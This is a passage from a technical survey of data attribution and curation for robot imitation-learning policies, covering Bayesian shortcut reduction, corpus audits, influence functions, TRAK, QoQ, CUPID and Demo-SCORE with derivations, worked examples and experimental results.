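Both groups try to reduce the shortcut by factorising the policy with Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell) \propto p(a\mid v)\;p(\ell\mid v,a)$$

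The first factor covers actions plausible in the scene, and the second measures how well each one fits the instruction. LangForce adds a training reward for actions that reveal more about the instruction than the image does. In a simulator based on real robot set-ups, this raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%.

BayesVLA, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains the vision-only part first and adds language afterwards. In tests on a modified version of LIBERO, three earlier VLAs succeeded in 90% to 98% of trials when only the wording of the instruction changed, but in at most 1% when the instruction named a different object. BayesVLA succeeded in 10% of those different-object trials. If a policy still succeeds when the instruction is reworded, that may therefore be a sign that it hardly uses the text.

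A follow-up paper, *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that success with unseen objects rose from 56% with one-stage training to 84% with two-stage training. Comparisons with other groups' models are less reliable, because $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 48% in the 2025 paper and 84% in the 2026 one on the same pick-and-place benchmark with familiar objects. The later figure matches BayesVLA's original score.

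### Corpus checks before training

The simplest check is a table of counts. For each recorded property, such as the source dataset, camera, scene or operator, an auditor counts how often each value occurs with each task, adjusts for the mixture weights and computes the mutual information between the property and the task. Empty cells show which episodes to add. Rare tasks can inflate the mutual information, because an instruction that occurs only once predicts its laboratory perfectly. Grouping instructions by skill and object reduces this problem, and repeating the calculation with shuffled task labels shows how much mutual information arises by chance.

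Auditors have to check the images for properties that nobody recorded. They can train a classifier to predict the task from the first frame and test it on held-out episodes. High accuracy may be harmless, because the objects in a scene can legitimately indicate the task, as when the scene contains only a drawer. Auditors should therefore repeat the test with the objects and the robot masked. If the background alone still predicts the task, an agent could learn to use it as a shortcut. Diversity and disparity scores can help locate such problems, and auditors should also count tasks separately for each cluster within a sub-dataset.

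These checks can miss combinations of properties. Suppose a corpus shows the cup task on a white table filmed from the left and on a black table filmed from the right, and the drawer task in the other two combinations, all equally often. Neither table colour nor camera position alone predicts the task, but together they determine it. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of properties grows.

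A policy also does not necessarily learn to rely on a correlation in its corpus. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) examines how the vision-language model underlying a policy affects the policy's use of shortcuts. In *APT*, the one-stage and two-stage policies differed even though neither used extra language data. Xing and colleagues did not identify which cues the policies trained on Open X-Embodiment use.

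Correlations are hardest to find when nobody thought to measure them. In Agia's Bookshelf experiment, covered later, the suspected cue is a white background, which an image check could detect. But *PerturBot* (2026) also describes shortcuts in wording and movement, and notes that they stay predictive when more demonstrations of the same kind are added. If one laboratory always starts with the arm raised, the joint readings identify the laboratory from the first step, and a classifier that sees only the background will miss this cue.

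## Tracing one action to episodes with influence functions

Suppose a trained robot closes its gripper too early, and an engineer wants to know which demonstrations made that action likely. Retraining without each of the 160 episodes in turn would take 160 training runs. Influence functions need only one trained policy, because they calculate how its weights would shift if one training example counted slightly more or less.

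Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets and linear models. Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

### Deriving the formula

Let $z=(s,a)$ be one of $N$ training pairs, $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss, and $\hat\theta$ the weights that minimise the average loss $\mathcal{L}_{bc}$. Give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and train again:

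$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\big[\mathcal{L}_{bc}(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new weights satisfy

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{bc}(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$. By the chain rule, the first term becomes $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The second term becomes $\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$. Rearranging gives

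$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

For any number $f(\theta)$ that describes the policy's behaviour, another use of the chain rule gives the influence function:

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

Each pair has a weight of $1/N$ in the average loss, so deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$. Multiplying the influence by $-1/N$ therefore predicts the effect of deletion.

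The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives, curves upwards in every direction, and has reached its minimum. Neural networks usually break these assumptions. If the loss is flat or curves downwards in some direction, $H^{-1}$ may not exist or may be misleading. Koh and Liang use damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, the inverse multiplies the gradient in that direction by 1,000, but with $\lambda=0.01$ it multiplies it by only about 91. Damping makes the calculation stable but understates changes in directions that the data barely constrain.

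Koh and Liang tested the damped formula on a network that recognised handwritten digits and had 2,616 weights, compared with billions in large robot policies. For the 100 most influential training examples, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. After deleting each example, they continued training from the existing weights, so the test measures how well the formula predicts a local adjustment. Training from scratch might produce different weights.

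### Action influence

To trace one action, let $f$ be its log-probability. For an action $a'$ that the robot took in state $s'$, Agia and colleagues define the action influence of a training pair $(s,a)$ as

$$\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a;\pi_\theta)$$

The first gradient is the direction to move the weights to make the robot's action more likely. The last gradient, combined with the minus sign, is the direction the training pair pushes the weights. If the two directions agree, after allowing for the Hessian, the score is positive, and giving the pair more weight in training would make the action more likely. A negative score means the pair makes the action less likely. Pairs that the policy already fits closely have small gradients and therefore little influence.

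Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as a measure of resistance from the other training data. If thousands of steps constrain the weights in some direction, shifting the weights that way would raise the loss on all of them, so one more pair has little effect. A single demonstration of twisting off a lid may therefore have far more influence on a twisting action than any one reaching step has on a reaching action.

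The most influential examples don't have to resemble the case being explained. In one of Koh and Liang's experiments, a network classified images as dogs or fish, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were of dogs.

A high score also does not mean that the action was good. Agia and colleagues stress that action influence identifies the data that led to an action, regardless of the outcome. The next section covers performance influence, which takes the outcome into account.

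### A policy with one weight

A very small policy shows how accurate the estimate is. It has one weight and outputs $a=\theta s$, with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta s-a)^2$ for each pair. The four training pairs $(s,a)$ are (1,1), (1,1), (2,2) and (1,3). In the first three, the action equals the state, but in the last it is three times as large. The best weight is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum s\,a}{\sum s^2} = \frac{1+1+4+3}{1+1+4+1} = \frac{9}{7} \approx 1.286$$

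The second derivative of each loss is $s^2$, so the Hessian of the average loss is $H = 7/4$. The gradient for the last pair is $(\hat\theta s-a)s = 9/7-3 = -12/7$, which gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\frac{4}{7}\times\left(-\frac{12}{7}\right) = \frac{48}{49} \approx 0.980$$

Deleting the pair means setting $\epsilon=-1/4$, so the predicted change in the weight is $-12/49$, or about −0.245. The estimated new weight is $51/49\approx 1.041$. Retraining on the other three pairs gives a weight of exactly $6/6=1.000$, a change of $-2/7$, or about −0.286.

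The estimate is 6/7 of the true change because the formula uses the curvature from all four pairs, while the retrained policy has only three. The deleted pair's share of the curvature is its leverage:

$$h = \frac{s^2}{\sum_j s_j^2} = \frac{1}{7}$$

Dividing the estimate by $1-h$ corrects the error exactly in this example: $-\frac{12}{49}\div\frac{6}{7}=-\frac{2}{7}$. The other pairs can be checked in the same way.

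| Deleted pair | Loss gradient | Leverage | Estimated weight | Retrained weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), either copy | 0.286 | 1/7 | 1.327 | 1.333 |
| (2,2) | 1.143 | 4/7 | 1.449 | 1.667 |
| (1,3) | −1.714 | 1/7 | 1.041 | 1.000 |

Leverage can change the ranking of the estimates as well as their size. According to the uncorrected formula, deleting (1,3) would change the weight most. Deleting (2,2) actually changes it more, by 0.381 compared with 0.286, because (2,2) supplies over half of the curvature.

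Converting a change in the weight into a change in log-probability adds another error. Suppose the policy samples actions from a Gaussian with mean $\theta s$ and standard deviation 1, and takes action 3 in state 2. The formula predicts that deleting (1,3) will lower the log-probability of this action by 0.21, but retraining lowers it by 0.41. If the policy had taken its mean action of 2.571, the gradient of the log-probability would have been zero, so every training pair would have had an action influence of zero, even though deleting (1,3) makes that action less likely. Tracing the value of the action directly is therefore better for a policy that outputs a single action. Here, the formula predicts that the output in state 2 will fall from 2.571 to 2.082, and retraining gives 2.000.

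### Projecting the gradients

For a policy with ten million weights, the Hessian has $10^{14}$ entries, and the gradient for each training step takes 40 megabytes at four bytes per number. Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian by computing only its product with a gradient, which is about as fast as computing a gradient. They still have to solve a large system of equations for each prediction they want to explain.

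Agia and colleagues use *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), a method that needs less computation. *TRAK* first replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights. Each training example then affects the calculation only through $g_i$, the gradient of the network's output for that example, and the problem becomes an ordinary regression with these gradients as inputs. The approximation is exact for the one-weight policy. It becomes less reliable for a network if deleting data would move the weights far enough to change the gradients.

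The next step is random projection. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$ to get a much shorter vector, $\phi_i=P^\top g_i$. With enough dimensions, this approximately preserves the inner products between gradients. Agia and colleagues use 4,000 dimensions, so each gradient in the example above would shrink from 40 megabytes to 16 kilobytes. The influence of example $i$ on a new case $z'$ is then

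$$\phi(z')^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,q_i$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all the training examples. For a classifier, $q_i$ is one minus the probability that the model gives the correct answer, so well-learned examples get low scores.

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ approximates the Hessian using a form of the Gauss–Newton approximation, which leaves out the curvature of the network's output with respect to its weights. It needs only first derivatives and never produces negative curvature, but it can misestimate how much a change in the weights would raise the loss on the other data if the output curves sharply near the trained weights.

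Park and colleagues leave out the leverage correction because it made little difference in their experiments. Leaving it out may be less safe for small robot datasets. In a regression with $k$ inputs and $N$ examples, the average leverage is $k/N$ if $N$ is larger than $k$ and there is no damping. With $k = 4{,}000$ dimensions, the average leverage is 5% for 80,000 training steps but 50% for 8,000 steps, or 160 episodes of 50 steps each.

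TRAK also averages its scores over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Averaging reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs. Agia and colleagues used a single saved policy to limit computation, and they expect that using more policies would improve accuracy.

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that TRAK's linear approximation and projection can both introduce large errors, so its exact ranking may differ considerably from the true one. However, strongly influential examples still score well above weakly influential ones. An engineer can therefore treat the top 40 steps as a group worth examining, but the difference between third and ninth place may mean little.

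The paper's main theorems compare an example's influence on an identical test case with its influence on an unrelated one, but most real cases fall between these two. The theorems also assume more training examples than weights, which is far from true of a policy with ten million weights and 80,000 training steps.

### Dropping the Hessian and the gradient lengths

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, simplify the calculation further in a method called QoQ. They drop the Hessian and scale every gradient to length 1:

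$$g(s,a) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\|}$$

The score for two state-action pairs is the inner product of their scaled gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1. A positive score means that one more small training step on the first pair would also make the second pair's action more likely. The score does not measure the effect of deleting the first pair and retraining.

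Without the Hessian, the score ignores how sharply the loss on the other data rises when the weights change. Suppose the gradient of the traced action is (1,1), and two training pairs push the weights by (3,0) and (0,1). Plain inner products give scores of 3 and 1. If the curvature is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the corrected scores are 0.03 and 1, so the second pair now ranks higher.

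Koh and Liang found a similar problem in a simple model that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. Leaving out the Hessian made every training image of a seven appear to help the model recognise a test image of a seven, even though many of them made it less likely to do so.

Scaling the gradients keeps a few steps with very high loss from dominating the scores. It also discards the gradients' size, so a well-learned step with a tiny gradient counts as much as a surprising one. In the one-weight example, every pair would have a scaled gradient of 1 or −1, so the pair (1,3) would no longer stand out.

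Park and colleagues' experiments with image and language models suggest that such scores may not be reliable causal estimates. They trained models on random halves of a dataset and tested whether attribution scores predicted how the outputs would change. On the large models, neither gradient-agreement methods nor the earlier influence-function estimates made meaningful predictions. TRAK predicted the changes much better. Gradient agreement may still be good enough to separate useful episodes from harmful ones, which is what Lee and colleagues use QoQ to do.

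QoQ saves more computation by using gradients from only some layers and compressing them with another random projection. The choice of layers made little difference on the banana-grasping task described below. The selected data were 83.6% correct with gradients from the layers that output actions, 82.7% with those from the vision and language layers, and 82.1% with all of them, with error ranges of about one point. These results cover only one task. Gradients from the action layers could miss part of the difference between two episodes if the episodes differ mainly in how they train the vision layers, which might happen when a policy learns to rely on a background colour.

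### Substitutes for the likelihood

Diffusion and flow-matching policies need a substitute for the log-probability in action influence. Agia and colleagues rejected the denoising loss because the training steps with high scores rarely resembled the rollout steps they were meant to explain. This is weak evidence, since influential data need not look similar. They also cite studies of image generators in which another measure predicted the effect of deleting data better, and they adopted that measure:

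$$\ell_{\text{square}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,i}\Big[\big\|\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon,\;s,\;i\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction, $i$ is the denoising step, and $\bar\alpha_i$ sets how much of the original action remains. The measure is the average squared size of the predicted noise, which Agia and colleagues estimate from 64 random draws. They use its gradient for both the rollout step and the training step.

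The measure does not compare the prediction with the added noise, so it does not directly show how well the policy fits a step. In the one-weight example, the squared output would be the same for (1,1) and (1,3), although deleting one raises the weight and deleting the other lowers it. A diffusion policy avoids this complete tie because its network takes the recorded action, with noise added, as part of its input. But the score is no longer an estimate of the change in an action's log-probability, and is best used for ranking.

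Lee and colleagues used the flow-matching loss as a substitute for the likelihood when tracing GR00T N1, a vision-language-action model. This loss is the counterpart of the denoising loss that Agia and colleagues rejected, but it gave useful rankings. The two groups used different policies and tasks, and only one group dropped the Hessian, so their results don't show which substitute is better.

### From pairs of steps to whole episodes

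Action influence compares one training step with one action, but engineers usually keep or delete whole episodes. The simplest way to score an episode is to add up the influence of its steps. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *TUCO* to choose simulated demonstrations to use alongside real ones in training. They add the losses of all the steps in an episode and take the gradient of the total, and they do the same with the log-probabilities of the steps in a rollout. One calculation then gives the same total as scoring every pair of steps separately, which would take 90,000 scores for an episode and a rollout of 300 steps each.

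With sums, longer episodes tend to get larger scores, and influences with opposite signs cancel out. Suppose a training step shows a good grasp, and the behaviour to be explained has one grasping step and nine reaching steps. If the training step scores 0.9 on the grasping step and −0.1 on each reaching step, its total is zero.

QoQ therefore uses a maximum. It starts with a small validation set of demonstrations that show the desired behaviour, and gives each training step its highest score against any validation step:

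$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}} g(s',a')^\top g(s,a)$$

The grasping step in the example would score 0.9. However, taking the maximum can hide harm. A training step that scores 0.3 against one validation step and −0.9 against another gets 0.3, even though its scores sum to −0.6. A validation set for tracing a single action would contain only that action, so taking the maximum would have no effect.

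QoQ then averages the step scores over each episode. This removes the direct effect of length and reduces noise, but a short mistake has little effect on the episode's score. If ten steps in a 300-step episode teach the robot to drop a cup, they get only about 3% of the weight in the average. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that QoQ cannot keep the good parts of an episode and discard the rest.

Another problem with scoring episodes separately, Zhu and colleagues point out, is that the highest-ranked ones may be redundant. Ten near-identical demonstrations of a grasp can fill the top ten places and leave out a different demonstration that would add more.

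### Testing QoQ on mixed data

In simulation, Lee and colleagues tested QoQ on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in a bin, using ten successful episodes as the validation set. On a real robot, they used 60 successful and 40 failed attempts to grasp a banana. The two baseline methods searched for training steps that resembled the validation demonstrations. Behavior Retrieval compared states and actions, while Flow Retrieval compared motion between images. The table shows the percentage of selected steps that came from successful episodes.

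| Method | Simulated can | Real banana |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 55.4% | 58.7% |
| Flow Retrieval | 56.9% | 57.7% |
| Behavior Retrieval | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| QoQ | 99.4% | 83.6% |

Policies trained on QoQ's selection succeeded in 99.2% of simulated trials, compared with 76.0% for the best baseline. On the real robot, the rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. The reported gains of up to 23.2% and 30.0% are differences in percentage points. The real-robot rates are averages of three runs, with wide margins of 8.9 points for QoQ and 17.6 for the baseline. In simulation, Flow Retrieval produced the best baseline policy even though Behavior Retrieval selected more steps from successful episodes, so accuracy at spotting failures again did not predict which data would train the better policy.

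The comparison gave QoQ some advantages. Lee and colleagues set the number of selected episodes to the true number of successes, which an engineer may not know. In the simulated task, successful and failed episodes began with the same reaching movement, so the researchers removed this movement from QoQ's validation set but kept it for the baselines, which performed poorly without it.

The baselines also selected individual steps, whereas QoQ selected whole episodes. If a baseline selected a harmless reaching step from a failed episode, that counted as an error, while QoQ could reject the whole episode based on its later steps. Some of the improvement may therefore come from averaging over episodes, which could also be done with a similarity search.

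Ablations on the banana task support this. When Lee and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average over the validation steps, QoQ became less accurate and its policies succeeded less often. Selecting individual steps instead of whole episodes also lowered the success rate. In preliminary experiments, step-by-step selection chose too many grasping moments and filtered out reaching movements.

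Another test had no failed episodes. The training data had 20 episodes each of the robot moving a peach, a mango, a snack and some gum, and the validation demonstrations showed it moving a banana. A policy trained on the half that QoQ selected moved the banana successfully in 93.3% of trials, compared with 20% for Behavior Retrieval. Lee and colleagues also repeated the ranking with three random seeds and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, where 1 means they are identical. QoQ scored 0.77, Flow Retrieval 0.70 and Behavior Retrieval 0.33, so even with QoQ an episode's exact position depended partly on the seed.

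QoQ can also use rollouts as validation data. For a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues ran the existing policy 20 times and got 5 successes and 15 failures. They scored each training episode against the successes and against the failures, then subtracted the second score from the first, giving more weight to the larger group. A policy trained on the 100 top-scoring episodes did better than one trained on all 150.

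The DROID test used more varied data, recorded in different places and from different camera angles. It included 133 successful and 67 failed episodes of moving pens and pencils. With 20 successful episodes for validation, QoQ identified successful episodes more accurately than either baseline. Random selection would have been right about two-thirds of the time, because about two-thirds of the episodes were successful. Lee and colleagues did not train policies on the selected DROID episodes, so the test does not show whether QoQ's selections would have improved a robot's performance.

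## Tracing success and failure to episodes

Action influence measures how strongly a training episode supports an action and ignores what happens afterwards. Suppose a robot twice picks up a mug by its rim and carries it towards a shelf. The mug arrives on the first run but slips and falls on the second. Action influence would give the rim grasp much the same top-ranked episodes in both runs. To find which episodes make mugs fall, an engineer needs a score that includes the outcome.

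Agia and colleagues developed CUPID, which estimates how much one whole episode affects the policy's expected success. They call this score performance influence.

### Deriving performance influence

As with a single training step, the derivation gives an episode $\xi$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in training. Let $\ell_{\text{traj}}(\xi)$ be the episode's average loss over its $T$ steps, and let $J$ be the policy's expected return, with 1 for success and −1 for failure. The influence formula then gives

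$$\Psi_\pi(\xi) = \frac{dJ}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla_\theta J^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{traj}}(\xi)$$

The last gradient comes from the training data. The first is harder to compute because $J$ depends on how the world responds to the robot, such as whether a wet mug slips. Nobody has a formula for that response, so $J$ can't be differentiated directly.

The probability of a rollout $\tau$ is a product of the probability of its starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the world's probability for each next state:

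$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

For any positive function, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the starting state and the world drop out of the gradient because they do not contain $\theta$. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int R(\tau)\,p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\Big]$$

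An engineer can estimate this average by running the robot, without a model of the world. Reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and error, uses the same step in an algorithm called REINFORCE. Substituting the result into the first formula produces one action influence $\Psi_a$ for every pairing of a rollout step with a training step:

$$\Psi_\pi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

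An episode $\xi$ has a high score $\Psi_\pi(\xi)$ if training on it makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely and the actions in failed rollouts less likely. For a corpus of $n$ episodes, $-\Psi_\pi(\xi)/n$ is the predicted change in expected return if the engineer deletes $\xi$ and retrains.

### A policy with one choice

Suppose a policy makes a single choice, to slide a box or to lift it, and has one weight that sets the odds. It learned from 80 sliding episodes and 40 lifting episodes, so it slides two-thirds of the time. Sliding always fails and lifting always succeeds. The formulas give these values:

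| Training episode | Influence on a sliding rollout | Influence on a lifting rollout | Performance influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding | 0.5 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Lifting | −1 | 2 | 1.33 |

The score for a sliding episode is $\frac{2}{3}\times(-1)\times 0.5 + \frac{1}{3}\times 1\times(-1) = -0.67$. Dividing this by −120 gives the predicted effect of deleting one sliding episode, a rise of 0.0056 in the expected return. Retraining on the other 119 episodes gives the same figure after rounding. The success rate rises by half as much, or 0.28 percentage points, because the return runs from −1 to 1.

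The prediction is less accurate for a large group of episodes. The summed scores of 40 sliding episodes predict that deleting them will raise the success rate from 33% to 44%, but retraining without them raises it to 50%. Each deletion makes the remaining sliding episodes more influential, and a simple sum doesn't account for this.

### The algorithm

CUPID applies the formula to recorded rollouts:

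1. Train a policy on all the episodes.
2. Run it $m$ times and record the states, the actions and whether each rollout succeeded.
3. Compute the action influence of every training step on every rollout step.
4. For each episode, add up these influences within each rollout, multiply the total by the rollout's return, and average over the rollouts.
5. Rank the episodes. To filter a corpus, remove the $k$ lowest; to choose among new recordings, add the $k$ highest. Then retrain.

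CUPID does not determine how many episodes to remove, so the engineer has to choose $k$. Scoring a whole dataset also takes about as much computation as training the policy. For diffusion policies, CUPID uses the substitute for the log-probability described earlier, so its scores can be used to rank episodes but not to predict a new success rate.

To investigate a single failure, an engineer can look at the totals from step 4 for that rollout alone, which show which episodes made that sequence of actions more likely. However, the return applies to the whole rollout. If a robot reaches and grasps perfectly but then drops the mug, the episodes it learned the reach and grasp from lose points along with those it learned the drop from. Successful rollouts contain similar reaches and restore some of those points, but only on average.

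### Learning from states instead

In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) proposed Demo-SCORE, a simpler way to use rollouts. They run the policy at several checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and label every state in a rollout with that rollout's outcome. For each checkpoint except the last, they train a small network to predict success from the robot's joint readings. They keep the network that predicts best on the last checkpoint's rollouts, average its predictions over each training episode, and drop episodes whose average falls below a threshold.

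In tests where the demonstrations mixed distinct strategies, Demo-SCORE raised success by an average of 15 to 35 percentage points in simulation and almost 30 points across four tasks with a real two-armed robot. For the task of picking up a strawberry, it mainly removed demonstrations that approached the strawberry from above, which the policy could not imitate reliably. It also needed few rollouts. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, average success was 79.9% without filtering, 92.0% when the classifiers were trained on ten rollouts per checkpoint, and 94.4% when they were trained on 100.

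However, Demo-SCORE measures only resemblance, because its classifier has no information about how an episode affected the policy's weights.

### Three tests on a robot arm

Agia and colleagues compared the two approaches on a Franka arm with one camera. They gave each method 25 rollouts of the original policy, then tested each retrained diffusion policy on 25 new rollouts.

In Figure-8, the robot ties a rope in a simplified cleat hitch, a knot that follows a figure-eight path. The 160 demonstrations are split evenly among four quality levels. The best are steady and free of mistakes, while the others vary in pace and include retries and recoveries. CUPID improved on the original policy's success rate by 38%, averaged over filtering old episodes and selecting new ones. It mostly kept the better demonstrations, whereas Demo-SCORE discarded some of them and kept worse ones. The episodes with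 recoveries seem to have done more harm than good here, although recoveries can in principle teach a policy to correct its errors. The test cannot separate the effect of the recoveries from that of the uneven pace.

In TuckBox, the robot has to move a box under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slides it there, and in 40 the operator first picks it up and puts it down in front of the shelf. Before the test, the researchers changed the mass distribution inside the box. This made sliding unreliable, and the camera could not detect the change. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time. Policies trained on data curated with CUPID used pick-and-place more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts, about as well as policies trained on data chosen with knowledge of the two strategies.

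Demo-SCORE could not run in TuckBox, because a classifier needs examples of both success and failure to learn to tell them apart. CUPID can rank episodes from failures alone. In the example with one choice, a sample of only failed slides would give each sliding episode a score of −0.5 and each lifting episode 1.

If a policy has no chance of succeeding, even after small changes to its weights, those changes do not affect its expected return, and every episode's true performance influence is zero. CUPID's ranking in TuckBox is therefore better understood as showing which episodes supported the observed failures than as estimating how much each one changed the success rate.

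The TuckBox result also depends on when the rollouts took place. With the original box, sliding might have worked, and the same 80 demonstrations might have scored well. Performance influence describes a policy in a particular environment, so an engineer needs rollouts under the conditions in which the robot fails.

### Why Demo-SCORE picks the wrong cue in Bookshelf

In Bookshelf, the robot has to take a target book off a shelf. If the book stands alone, it can pull horizontally. If another book lies on top, it has to pull vertically so that the upper book does not fall. The 120 demonstrations use the two motions equally often, but not against both backgrounds:

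| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book on top, vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

Of the demonstrations against a white background, 75% show a horizontal pull. The researchers tested the policy only against white, where it succeeded in 44% of rollouts and often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top.

Every rollout has a white background, so a classifier cannot use the background to separate successes from failures. It can use the book on top, because failures tend to occur when that book is present. Demo-SCORE therefore learned to associate a book on top with failure and gave low scores to demonstrations that contained one. Those demonstrations show the vertical pull, which the robot needed more examples of. Removing them would strengthen the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls.

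CUPID starts from the actions in the failed rollouts. The demonstrations that made a horizontal pull against white more likely were themselves horizontal pulls against white, so they received low scores. Filtering with CUPID raised the success rate to 84%. With 25 rollouts per policy, the 95% intervals are roughly 27% to 63% before filtering and 65% to 94% after, so chance in the test rollouts alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

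The removed demonstrations were all correct, since a horizontal pull is the right way to take out a book that stands alone. They did harm because there were so many of them. Removing 40 of the 60, for example, would leave 20 of each motion against white. But removing horizontal pulls also makes vertical pulls more common overall, which might have improved even a policy that ignored the background, so the result does not prove that the policy was relying on the background.

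The comparison also put Demo-SCORE at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues used 100 to 125 rollouts from five checkpoints for their real tasks, whereas Agia and colleagues allowed 25 from one checkpoint, which ruled out checking the classifier against a different checkpoint. In the simulated peg task, omitting that check lowered average success from 94.4% to 88.5%. Agia and colleagues' version for the robot arm also used camera images. The original classifier used only joint readings, so it could not have detected the book on top directly, although it might have made other mistakes.

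### Human quality labels and policy success

RoboMimic is a set of simulated tasks, each with 300 demonstrations from operators of different skill and human labels for demonstration quality. Agia and colleagues used three of the tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), fitting a square nut onto a peg (Square), and moving an object with two arms (Transport). They trained about 500 policies and measured each policy's success rate over 500 rollouts.

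DemInf, the mutual-information filter, kept the demonstrations with the highest human ratings, but policies trained on CUPID's lower-rated selections did as well or better. When demonstrations were filtered directly by the human ratings, removing more of the low-rated ones steadily raised average quality but lowered success on two of the three tasks. Bedi similarly found that detecting faulty episodes did not necessarily produce a good policy.

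The effect of removing demonstrations varied by task. On Lift, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. On Transport, curation improved the policy. On Square, removing almost any demonstrations, even those with low ratings, made the policy worse. Agia and colleagues suggest that curation helps most on complex tasks that require precision, though three tasks are too few to establish this.

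In a later replication on Square using the same data splits, Zhu and colleagues found a half of the training set that produced a better policy than the full set. Their selection beat CUPID's selection of the same size by 14.2 percentage points. Some of the damage from filtering on Square may therefore have come from how CUPID chose the episodes.

A variant, CUPID-Quality, gives equal weight to performance influence and a second score that ignores success and failure and penalises episodes with extreme action influences. It produced the best RoboMimic policies overall and did better than plain CUPID on Figure-8. On Transport, its policy surpassed the published diffusion policy with less than a third of the demonstrations and less than a tenth of the weights. In TuckBox, however, it scored the more varied pick-and-place movements as poor quality, and its policies went back to sliding. DemInf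 failed in the same way. In Bookshelf, both methods scored the more uniform horizontal pulls higher and gained almost nothing.

### How many rollouts the scores need

CUPID used 25 rollouts for each real task and 100 for each simulated one. REINFORCE estimates are noisy with so few rollouts, because a single lucky or unlucky one changes the weight on hundreds of actions. Agia and colleagues argue that curation can tolerate this noise because it only has to rank helpful episodes above harmful ones.

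They tested this by repeating the RoboMimic rankings with between 1 and 100 rollouts. The results settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift and Square and after 50 to 100 on Transport. However, they judged stability by the human quality ratings of the selected episodes, and their own experiments show that those ratings predict policy success poorly. Two rankings can also have the same average quality but put different episodes at the top. The 25 rollouts used for the real tasks are at the low end of the range for the easier simulated tasks, and tying a knot is probably closer in difficulty to Transport.

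Counting failures as 0 instead of −1 also worked, but failed rollouts then contribute nothing, so the method may need more rollouts in total. Agia and colleagues suggest trying techniques from reinforcement learning to reduce the noise. One common technique subtracts the average return from each rollout's return. In TuckBox, where every rollout returned −1, this would have made every result zero and erased the signal.

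### Reusing the curated data for $\pi_0$

Calculating these scores for a large vision-language-action model takes a lot of compute, so Agia and colleagues instead fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on the Figure-8 and TuckBox episodes that CUPID had chosen using small diffusion policies. The TuckBox instruction was to move the box under the shelf, and it did not specify how.

Policies trained on the curated data did much better than those trained on the uncurated data. Pretraining on many robots and tasks did not stop $\pi_0$ from imitating clumsy demonstrations or a strategy that no longer worked. $\pi_0$ did better than the diffusion policy on the uncurated data, but on the curated data it roughly matched it or did slightly worse. That may be because the data was selected using the diffusion policy's rollouts and so suited that policy better.

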